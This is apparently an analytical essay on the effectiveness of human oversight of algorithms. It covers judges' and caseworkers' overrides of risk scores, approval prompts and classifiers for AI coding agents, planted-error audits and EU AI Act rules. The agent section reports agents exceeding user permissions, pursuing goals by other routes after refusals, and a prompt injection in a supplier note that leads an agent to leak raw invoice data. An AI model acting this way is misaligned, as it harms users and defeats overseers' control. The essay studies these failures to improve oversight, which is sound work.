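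For a long time, the main field evidence in favour of reviewers was the study from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that Green accepts as an exception to his criticism. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool showed them a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risks of another report and of child services removing the child from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, but a worker could still decline it if a supervisor approved.

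A technical fault then gave some families the wrong score, partly because database queries returned zeros instead of records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and checked how workers had responded to the faulty ones.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the tool had labelled mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore overrode mistaken labels only a little more often than mandatory labels in general. If one label in five was mistaken, the difference would correspond to a d′, which measures how well workers distinguished mistaken labels from correct ones, of only about 0.3.

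The reviewers were much better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent if the correct score was higher and about 30 per cent if it was not. For families who should have received the mandatory label, the investigation rate stayed about the same even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

The correct score is only the tool's own prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a decision was right. But later events support the workers' decisions. Among the cases they investigated with a displayed score between 11 and 15, child services went on to provide services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

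The workers had unusual advantages. They had heard the call and could look up the real records, so they were well placed to notice when the tool had missed a family's history. They might have found it harder to notice when the tool produced the wrong result from correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether newer staff would do as well. The data end in December 2017, so the study is now mainly historical evidence that experienced staff could correct a particular kind of error.

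Grimon and Mills provide stronger and more recent evidence from a large county in Colorado. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would go into foster care. They did not have to use the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available.

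Children whose teams had access to the score went to hospital with injuries 21 per cent less often. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that only just reached statistical significance. The teams investigated no more families than before, but they chose more of the children who were later harmed and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more of the children with high scores.

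The teams did not simply follow the score, which summarised the family's history with child services but left out an essential part of the case, the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could receive a low score, even though state law required an investigation. The notes suggest that this summary left the teams freer to discuss what had changed in the family. The benefits were greatest in complex cases, including those where workers had expressed uncertainty.

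The trial measured the effect of adding an algorithm to human decisions, not of adding a reviewer to an algorithm. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, because that would have been unlawful and impractical, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate how such a group would have done. They conclude that workers with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and better than a rule requiring investigation above a certain score. This is good evidence for combining worker and algorithm, though weaker than the randomised result about hospital visits.

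### Who receives the overrides

An average can hide overrides that favour some groups. In Kentucky, a reform gave bail judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Lee and colleagues report that the economist Alex Albright found judges overrode it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, which also widened the racial gap.

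Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern in sentencing in Virginia. Age, marital status and employment predicted more lenient departures from the algorithm's advice, while Black defendants received longer sentences than it suggested. Leniency towards young people may reflect a deliberate view that they deserve less punishment, since a risk score does not measure what someone deserves. The racial difference is much harder to defend in that way.

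In the mid-Atlantic city, defendants whom judges detained against the algorithm's advice were more often male, non-white, homeless or without a listed telephone. They also had more previous arrests, so these figures do not by themselves show discrimination. Angelova and colleagues therefore estimated release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm, and the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer.

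Evidence on gender is less settled. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the Dane County trial, found hints that the tool made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the trial's finding of no significant change in error rates held across gender and race.

Child welfare workers seem to have reduced racial gaps. Lee and colleagues report that Cheng and colleagues studied Allegheny County in 2022 and found a gap of 9 per cent between Black and white children's investigation rates under the workers' decisions, against 20 per cent if the algorithm had decided alone. A smaller gap does not prove that the individual decisions were better, since workers could narrow it by missing children in danger. Grimon and Mills checked for such harm in a Colorado trial.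 When teams had the risk score, they investigated fewer of the Black children rated as low-risk, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm to these children. But only 4 per cent of the children were Black, so the trial could have missed a real increase.

### When the score depends on the choice of model

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues tested a different kind of fault, an arbitrary choice between two similarly accurate models. The models differed only in that one was trained on a single year of past admissions and the other on two.

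When the two models disagreed about an applicant, usually by one or two points, showing officers the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. There was also no clear effect among the strongest applicants or when the models disagreed widely.

The experiment could have missed an effect large enough to matter to applicants. Lee and colleagues say the data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But the university admitted only about 4 per cent of these applicants, so an increase of one point would improve their chances by about a quarter.

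Neither model's score was known to be wrong, so there was no error for officers to catch. Lee and colleagues accept that their findings do not show officers performed the oversight that policies expect. The results, published in 2026, also come from the 2021–22 admissions cycle.

### Why some reviewers do better than others

The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but comparing the reviewers' working conditions rules out some simple explanations.

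| Reviewers | Time | What they knew that the algorithm did not | Authority to disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city | Hearings usually under five minutes | Details of the charge, address, a pretrial officer's notes | Full |
| Allegheny call workers | Enough to look up records | The call and, during the fault, the correct records | Full in most cases, but a supervisor had to approve some overrides |
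| Colorado teams | A few minutes per family | The new allegation and recent changes in the family | Full, if the team was unanimous |
| Admissions officers | Under pressure from rising numbers of applications | Recommendation letters and the university's priorities | Full |

Time alone does not explain the results. The Colorado teams also decided within minutes, yet children did better when the teams had the score. But each case had several people working on it, and typically one looked up records while another took notes. The bail judges usually made up their minds alone from a written report before the hearing, without having heard from the defendant or either lawyer. More time might help these judges only if they used it to learn something relevant.

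Independent information seems to matter more, if reviewers can tell which parts are useful. The Colorado teams knew what the caller had just alleged, which bears directly on whether a child is in danger. The bail judges also had information that the algorithm did not use, but most of the judges decided worse with it. Angelova and colleagues suggest that teaching judges to focus on the most relevant extra facts, such as a defendant's ability to pay, may improve their decisions, but they did not test such training.

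All these reviewers could disagree with the algorithm, and most did so regularly. The Allegheny workers overrode about a third of the mandatory labels even though they needed a supervisor's approval. But the authority to disagree was not enough for good oversight, since the bail judges had as much of it as anyone and mostly used it badly.

The consequences of disagreeing are harder to compare because most of the studies did not measure them. In Colorado, workers faced no professional penalty for ignoring the score. For bail judges, a mistake is visible if they release someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can observe it if they detain someone who would have behaved well. In a 2025 paper, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent.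 Albright thinks the recommendation may have reduced judges' liability for mistakes. If so, judges who agree with the algorithm may be doing so simply because it protects them from blame.

Elections can also change a judge's incentives. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much less likely to override recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their override rate returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct by defendants changed little over those months.

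## Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent takes a long series of actions, and the result of each one shapes the next, whereas a bail judge who sees a risk score makes one decision about one output. A coding agent asked to fix a bug reads files, edits them, runs the program, processes the error message and tries again. A session can run to hundreds of such rounds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). Some actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file that has no backup, cannot be undone.

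The reviewer is usually the person who wanted the work done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that this person has to pursue their own goal while judging what each step might damage. To do both, they would need to read plans, commands and intermediate results, which the agent produces faster than they can read. Nearly all the evidence on how people handle this comes from software development. Developers understand commands better than most people do, so other users would probably find the task harder.

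### From a proposed action to a click

A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that carries out the actions the model proposes. An approval prompt comes between the proposal and the action.

1. The model writes out an action, such as a command that deletes a file.
2. The harness compares the action with its rules, which allow it, block it or require a person's decision.
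3. If a person has to decide, the agent waits while the screen shows the action and a choice: allow it once, allow it and stop asking, or refuse.
4. The harness carries out the action or reports the refusal, and the model uses the result to choose its next step.

The person typically sees the command, which may reveal little about its effect. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a dense line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and then searches the file for both words. A short command can be just as hard to judge. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

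Choosing "always allow" also turns off approval prompts for later actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent search for pricing data and, tired of prompts, chooses "always allow". The permission covers the search tool in any folder, so no prompt appears when the agent later searches the user's entire home directory. The same choice for an email tool would cover every future recipient and attachment.

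Li and colleagues replayed 50 real work sessions and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, such as deleting a folder in a different project. A standing "always allow" permission would have stopped none of them, because it lets later actions through without asking again. The researchers' own system, which ties each permission to particular folders, recipients and effects, flagged 278. They defined what counted as going too far, which favours their system but doesn't affect the result for "always allow".

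An agent may pursue the same goal after a user refuses its request, because developers design agents to look for another way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued by other means. The practitioner could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out any approach that needs the password.

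### Who sets the trigger

The vendor first decides which of an agent's actions need approval, and vendors differ in what they decide. Zhong and colleagues compared the default rules that six coding agents apply to their built-in file tools.

| Agent | Changing files in the project folder | Files outside the project folder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (manual mode) | Prompt | Prompt |
| Codex | No prompt | Prompt to read, changes blocked |
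| OpenCode | No prompt | Prompt |
| Gemini CLI | Prompt | Blocked |
| Cursor | No prompt | No prompt |
| VS Code Copilot | Prompt | Blocked |

Whether a person reviews an edit depends on which product they installed. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running and 16 let users limit what it could reach. None relied on a language model alone to decide which actions were safe.

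Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has since moved much closer to that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that new sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" since 14 August unless someone has set another default. In this mode a second model, the classifier, does most of the reviewing. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, while most shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project go to the classifier. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries something else or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, limits that Anthropic chose, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

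Users can change much of this, and many do. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5 per cent allow any shell command and another 43 per cent have rules with nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission checks bypassed. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the users' rules, so in that mode the vendor's decision about when to check a command overrides the user's. An employer can override both by requiring one mode for all staff or turning auto mode off.

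People also let agents act without case-by-case approval more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures from February 2026. New users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, against 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have partly replaced approving actions in advance with watching the agent and interrupting it, although the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

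### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's requests for approval, and in August it put the figure at 97 per cent. Rates this high do not prove that users approve requests without checking them, because if only one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, so they are willing to disagree with it. But they may often reject a plan because they wanted a different design, which has little to do with catching dangerous actions.

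Anthropic tested how many dangerous prompts people catch. It hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study, and partway through each session the prompt's text changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and let through only six that testers had refused.

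The testers worked in a test environment, where a destructive command could not harm their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its new default was safe. Even with these reservations, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent for a clearly dangerous command is so low that the ordinary prompt is probably not an adequate safeguard.

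The classifier's errors weaken the claim that it is the better reviewer. When Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can close some of these gaps, because only the user has the missing information. In the replay by Li and colleagues, auto mode stopped just six of the 291 actions that exceeded the user's permission, although many of those actions may have been harmless and auto mode looks mainly for danger.

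Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

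### Why people stop reading

Few people seem to review every action carefully. In a user study by Li and colleagues, only three of the 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Salerno and colleagues found a higher share of careful readers in the survey that followed their interviews. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent believed they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. Both results are self-reported, and the first comes from a very small group, so the true share of careful readers is uncertain.

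In interviews, practitioners explained why they approve agents' actions without checking them closely. One said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would read nothing, test the result and deliver it. A third had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

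Many practitioners save their attention for requests that seem risky. In the survey, 76.6 per cent looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent at unexpected ones. This is a sensible use of limited attention, provided that the prompt makes the risk clear. A third of respondents also said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn vendors against treating repeated approval as a preference, since a system that learned from the approvals of tired users would automatically approve actions they had not checked carefully.

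Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information for a real decision. A few reports involved both. In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, nobody could fully repair the damage.

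These figures do not show how often human review fails, because people rarely file a report when they save a folder by refusing an action. The most common failure in this collection was that no review took place. The users in those 80 reports had switched approval off, so clearer wording would have come too late for them. But Zhong and colleagues believe that better and fewer prompts would have kept them from switching it off.

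### Four ways to show the same request

Even an attentive reviewer can miss a danger created by earlier steps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

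In the experiment, published in November 2026, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The researchers assigned 20 volunteers to each of four displays.

| Display | What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
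| Exact action | The precise details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Chronological log | Also the user's original instruction and all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence display | The same facts as the log, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

For the invoices, the consequence display showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw rows and that the action would send it to the auditor. The display did not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction.

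Reviewers with the fuller displays refused more requests of both kinds, but they were also better at telling the two kinds apart, so greater suspicion alone does not explain the result. Their sensitivity (d′) was about 1.8 with the consequence display, compared with 1.3 with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Unsafe approvals were an estimated 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence display had no advantage over the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Reviewers with either display approved 7 of 30 such requests.

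In daily work, far fewer than half of requests are likely to be unsafe. If 100 out of 10,000 were, reviewers who performed like these volunteers would stop about 31 more unsafe requests with the consequence display than with the conventional prompt, but would also refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. This may be worthwhile if a mistaken refusal means one more attempt and a mistaken approval leaks a client's data. But decisions also take twice as long with the consequence display. A hundred prompts would take 55 minutes instead of 27, and people who find 27 minutes intolerable already turn prompts off.

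Real users are probably also more reluctant to refuse. The volunteers turned down 8 per cent of legitimate requests even with the conventional prompt, whereas Claude Code's users reject only 3 per cent of all prompts. Hossain and colleagues add that reviewers may come to trust the statement of consequences too much. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the statement missed 13 of 120 violations. The researchers propose testing whether people notice when it is wrong.

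### Whether Article 14 fits agents

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that Article 14, the AI Act's oversight rule for high-risk systems, assumes that people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for that, particularly when several interact. An automatic kill-switch works only if someone has foreseen the event that should trigger it. A rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has taken an irreversible step.

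Gardhouse and colleagues also note that many agents are not high-risk systems, so Article 14 does not apply to them. It would cover an agent that assesses benefit claims, but normally not one that writes software for a shop. Where the article does apply, they think deployers have no clear duty to implement the provider's oversight measures. That gap matters a great deal if the deployer can switch approval off in a settings file.

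The evidence from coding agents supports the first half of their argument, that people cannot follow everything an agent does. It is less clear that they legally have to, since Article 14 does not generally require a person to take part in each decision. A provider could argue that a person oversees an agent effectively by reviewing its plan, limiting what it can access and approving or rejecting the few irreversible steps. The stop button requirement is harder to meet, because stopping an agent does not reverse what it has already done, such as sending an email.

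### Reviewing plans, limits and irreversible steps

Plans are the easiest of these to review, since the person reads one document before the agent acts. The 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people engage with them. But an agent may depart from its plan when it meets an obstacle. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed the agent would follow its plan, which is risky if they then stop watching it.

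Limits on what an agent can do apply even when nobody is reviewing its actions. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, from October 2025, describes a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which Claude Code can change files only in its working folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. Claude Code runs commands inside these limits without asking, and prompts the user when an action would cross them. In Anthropic's own use, this cut the number of prompts by 84 per cent, and most of the remaining prompts should be more worth reading. The figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. By May 2026 Anthropic had put most of its engineering effort for agent safety into limits of this kind.

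Limiting an agent's access protects only what the agent can't reach. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that deleted project files inside a sandbox. They also found reports of sandboxes that blocked so much legitimate work that users turned them off. Even within its limits, an agent can do more than the user wanted. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others too.

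People may also be poor at writing limits in advance. In an experiment by Yan, described by Salerno and colleagues, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules they wrote themselves blocked less overreach than either approval of each action or review by a model. Ready-made limits may work better. When Li and colleagues offered permissions restricted to a particular folder or recipient, people chose a standing permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions, compared with 13.3 per cent when the only standing option covered the whole tool. Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred the restricted version.

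One approach is to make as many actions as possible reversible and ask the user to approve only the rest. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. It prompts the user before sensitive access, such as reading a private key, because nobody can undo the disclosure of a secret. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes before they reached the real files. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

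This solves the timing problem, since the reviewer can examine the changes after the agent has finished and before they take effect. The reviewer still has to notice any mistakes, and 42.1 per cent of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues sometimes cut short or skip their reading of an agent's reasoning because of time, tiredness or too much information. The method also covers only files, so a person who wants to review a payment or a message to a customer has to do so before the agent acts.

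Fewer prompts may also leave reviewers less able to deal with those that remain. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a machine does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. It recommends that developers build in pauses to help users catch up on what the agent is doing. It also suggests that employers rotate reviewers before their attention fades and make sure they keep practising the underlying work.

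## How the effectiveness of oversight could be tested

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends whether to grant each loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The bank can show an inspector its training records and override button without knowing how many wrong recommendations its officers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to examine this kind of oversight. Auditors can work through a checklist of required steps, or researchers can measure whether the officers detect and correct errors.

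### One lending system, examined in two ways

| Requirement in Article 14 | Question on a checklist | Question for an empirical test |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of automation bias | Has someone told the officers that people tend to trust such systems too much? | Do officers accept wrong recommendations in cases they would have decided correctly alone? |
| Understanding of the system's limits | Have the officers completed suitable training? | Can they pick out the kinds of application that the system gets wrong? |
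| Ability to override | Does the screen let them change the recommendation? | What shares of the wrong and the correct recommendations do they override? |
| Ability to stop the system | Is there a stop button? | If the system starts to fail, how many decisions go out before somebody stops it? |

An auditor could answer the checklist questions in a day or two, but the checklist could be extended indefinitely. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that it could also cover the officers' skills or the maximum length of a shift, in any amount of detail. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a bank could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option.

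Some checklist questions do expose serious faults. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), mentions organisations where reviewers may dispute only a limited number of decisions, or face bad consequences for disputing one.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results are unclear. This would save money, but it would miss the case critics worry about most, a bank that does perfectly on the checklist but whose officers catch no errors. It seems better to fail any arrangement that does badly on the checklist and to run the empirical test on those that pass.

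### Planting errors

Airport security already has a test of this kind. The EDPS describes software that inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A bank could adapt this method.

1. It draws a random sample of 1,100 past applications whose correct outcome follows clearly from its lending rules. Two senior officers confirm each outcome independently.
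2. In 100 of these cases it replaces the correct recommendation with a wrong one, such as a refusal based on a misread salary. It leaves the other 1,000 recommendations correct.
3. It mixes the cases into the officers' normal work over several weeks. The officers know that tests take place, but not which cases belong to them.
4. Software intercepts their decisions on the test cases before any letter or payment goes out.
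5. The bank calculates the detection rate from the 100 wrong recommendations and the false override rate from the 1,000 correct ones.
6. It uses both rates to estimate how many errors would remain with review and without it.

Suppose that the officers override 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 3 per cent of the correct ones, and that the system is normally wrong in 2 per cent of cases. In 10,000 applications, they would correct 160 errors but create 294, so the total would rise from 200 to 334. A bank that reported only the 80 per cent detection rate would hide this increase. To reduce errors overall at that detection rate, the officers would have to override less than about 1.6 per cent of correct recommendations.

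The result depends heavily on which mistakes the bank plants. Officers will notice a salary of three euros a month more easily than one that is wrong by a fifth. The bank can copy mistakes that appeals have revealed, but the ones nobody has noticed may be harder to spot. It also has to keep planted mistakes rare, or the officers will probably do better in the test than in ordinary work.

The officers also have less information when they review a past case. They cannot phone the applicant's employer about a loan decided last year without causing confusion. Child welfare workers seem to have done well partly because they knew things that the algorithm did not, so a test on closed files may underestimate reviewers who normally make such enquiries. The bank could prepare realistic answers to these enquiries in advance.

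Official advice differs on where to plant the errors. AESIA recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deployers would use before launch and in training. In one example, an insulin pump's software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to reject it and enter the right one. AESIA would allow this mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a live system could lead to a real one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends planting anomalies regularly wherever they would not affect individuals or the reviewers' performance.

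AESIA's caution makes sense for insulin, but reviewers who know they are being tested are likely to be more careful than usual. Anthropic avoided this problem by telling the testers of its approval prompts that they were taking part in a coding study. For loans, a live test with reliable interception would probably be more realistic.

### How many errors to plant

A detection rate from a small test is only an estimate. If the true rate is *d* and the bank plants *n* errors, about 95 per cent of such tests will give a result within this distance of the true rate:

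1.96 × √(*d*(1 − *d*)/*n*)

If reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors, a test with 100 planted errors measures that rate to within about ±8 percentage points, and a test with 25 measures it to within about ±16. A bank that planted 25 could therefore measure a rate as low as 64 per cent or as high as 96. Halving the margin requires four times as many planted errors, so a margin of ±4 points requires about 400.

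The formula treats each planted error as independent evidence. If some officers are much better than others, the real margin of error is wider, because several results from one officer provide less information about the whole group than the same number of results from different officers.

If 20 officers each receive five planted errors, the bank learns a fair amount about the group but very little about any one officer. An officer who catches only half of all errors still has a 19 per cent chance of catching at least four out of five. Comparing two ways of working also takes larger numbers. The bank needs roughly 300 planted errors for each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference when officers catch 70 per cent of errors one way and 80 per cent the other.

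Measuring the false override rate also takes a large sample, because small differences in it matter. In the example, the officers override 30 of 1,000 correct recommendations, a rate of 3 per cent with a margin of error of about one percentage point. This is precise enough to show that they exceed their break-even rate of 1.6 per cent. With only 100 correct recommendations, the margin would be more than three points, too wide to tell whether they exceed it.

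Auditing ordinary decisions removes the need to plant mistakes, but it finds few errors. The EDPS gives the example of checking a 10 per cent sample of decision logs, which would be 1,000 files for 10,000 loan decisions. If the system is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, the sample will contain about 20 errors, so the share that human reviewers caught can be estimated to within about 18 percentage points at best.

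### A trial with 106,000 women

Tests with planted errors measure whether reviewers catch particular mistakes, but not whether the people affected end up better off. A randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden came much closer to measuring this. Gommers and colleagues published its full results in The Lancet in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*.

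About 106,000 women took part. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read it if the score was 9 or lower, and two read it if the score was 10, so every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent in the group without AI, and raised no more false alarms. The remaining cancers, found between screenings, were 12 per cent less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant and may be due to chance. The cancer news site ecancer (2026) reports that radiologists' reading workload was 44 per cent lower with AI in interim results.

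Interval cancers matter because screening can find tumours that would never have caused symptoms, so a higher detection rate does not prove that women benefit. A clear fall in interval cancers would have been stronger evidence. The trial's main purpose was to check that interval cancers were not appreciably more common with AI, and they were not. This is good evidence that the hospitals could save much of the second reader's time without harming patients.

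The trial tested a whole procedure, including the product, the threshold and the radiologists. It had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it does not show how many of the AI's mistakes the radiologists corrected. A hospital that sent fewer examinations to a second reader could not assume the same results.

Few other organisations could run such a trial. A bank can see whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. For most decisions like this, planted errors and expert audits are more realistic.

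### Evidence as a condition of use

Walter's policy brief *Human oversight done right*, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argues that the Act should use people to monitor AI "only when effective". It recommends testing oversight empirically for every high-risk application, giving reviewers feedback on their past decisions, and acknowledging in Article 14 how difficult people find it to judge algorithms' recommendations. The final Article 14 does not require such tests.

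How many tests are needed depends on what counts as one application. If all credit scoring is a single application, one large study could serve hundreds of banks, but it might miss a bank that gives its officers two minutes per file. A separate test at every bank would find that problem but cost far more. If a test shows that officers add more errors than they correct, it makes sense to remove them, but the system still needs some other safeguard against the errors that remain.

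Green proposes a broader, two-stage procedure for government algorithms. First, an agency has to explain in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. The procedure would ban some uses outright, and Green cites arguments that these should include facial recognition and predictive policing. For everything else, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. If the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone. If the decision follows fixed rules and the algorithm is well tested, the agency can rely mostly on it, and too much human involvement may even make decisions worse. In mixed cases, people stay in charge unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps them.

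The agency also has to show that its reviewers can do what it expects of them. Green suggests running laboratory experiments first with laypeople, which is quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. If the results are good enough to go ahead, the agency must keep monitoring how officials respond to the algorithm, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. Until an agency proves otherwise, Green would presume that oversight does not work.

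In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and must then get approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments need the City Council's permission to use surveillance technology. The council discusses each department's report at an open meeting before it votes. For state and federal agencies, Green would extend the American procedure in which agencies publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them.

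Few councillors could spot a badly designed experiment, so public approval can't replace competent statistics. But councillors are well placed to decide how many wrongful refusals are acceptable in return for fewer wrongful payments, which no experiment can settle. Green also expects the procedure to change who gets the blame. After a wrongful arrest, people would ask why the police chief had adopted the system, as well as whether the detective had checked its output.

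The weak point is that while an agency lacks evidence, Green defaults to human decision-making, which does not have to pass any comparable test. Most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, so keeping algorithms out until the evidence is complete can also harm people. A fairer procedure would test existing human decisions by the same standard.

### What official bodies ask for

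The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these turn the law's requirements into technical specifications and help providers show that they comply. One of these standards, on providers' quality management, became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

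The standard on human oversight is less advanced. The German standards body DIN's page on the draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), gives 7 October 2026 as the deadline for public comments. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which the European standards bodies skip the formal vote if this consultation goes well and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use this procedure here, the first edition could appear with known criticisms unanswered.

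| Document | Legal force | What it includes on measurement | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|---|
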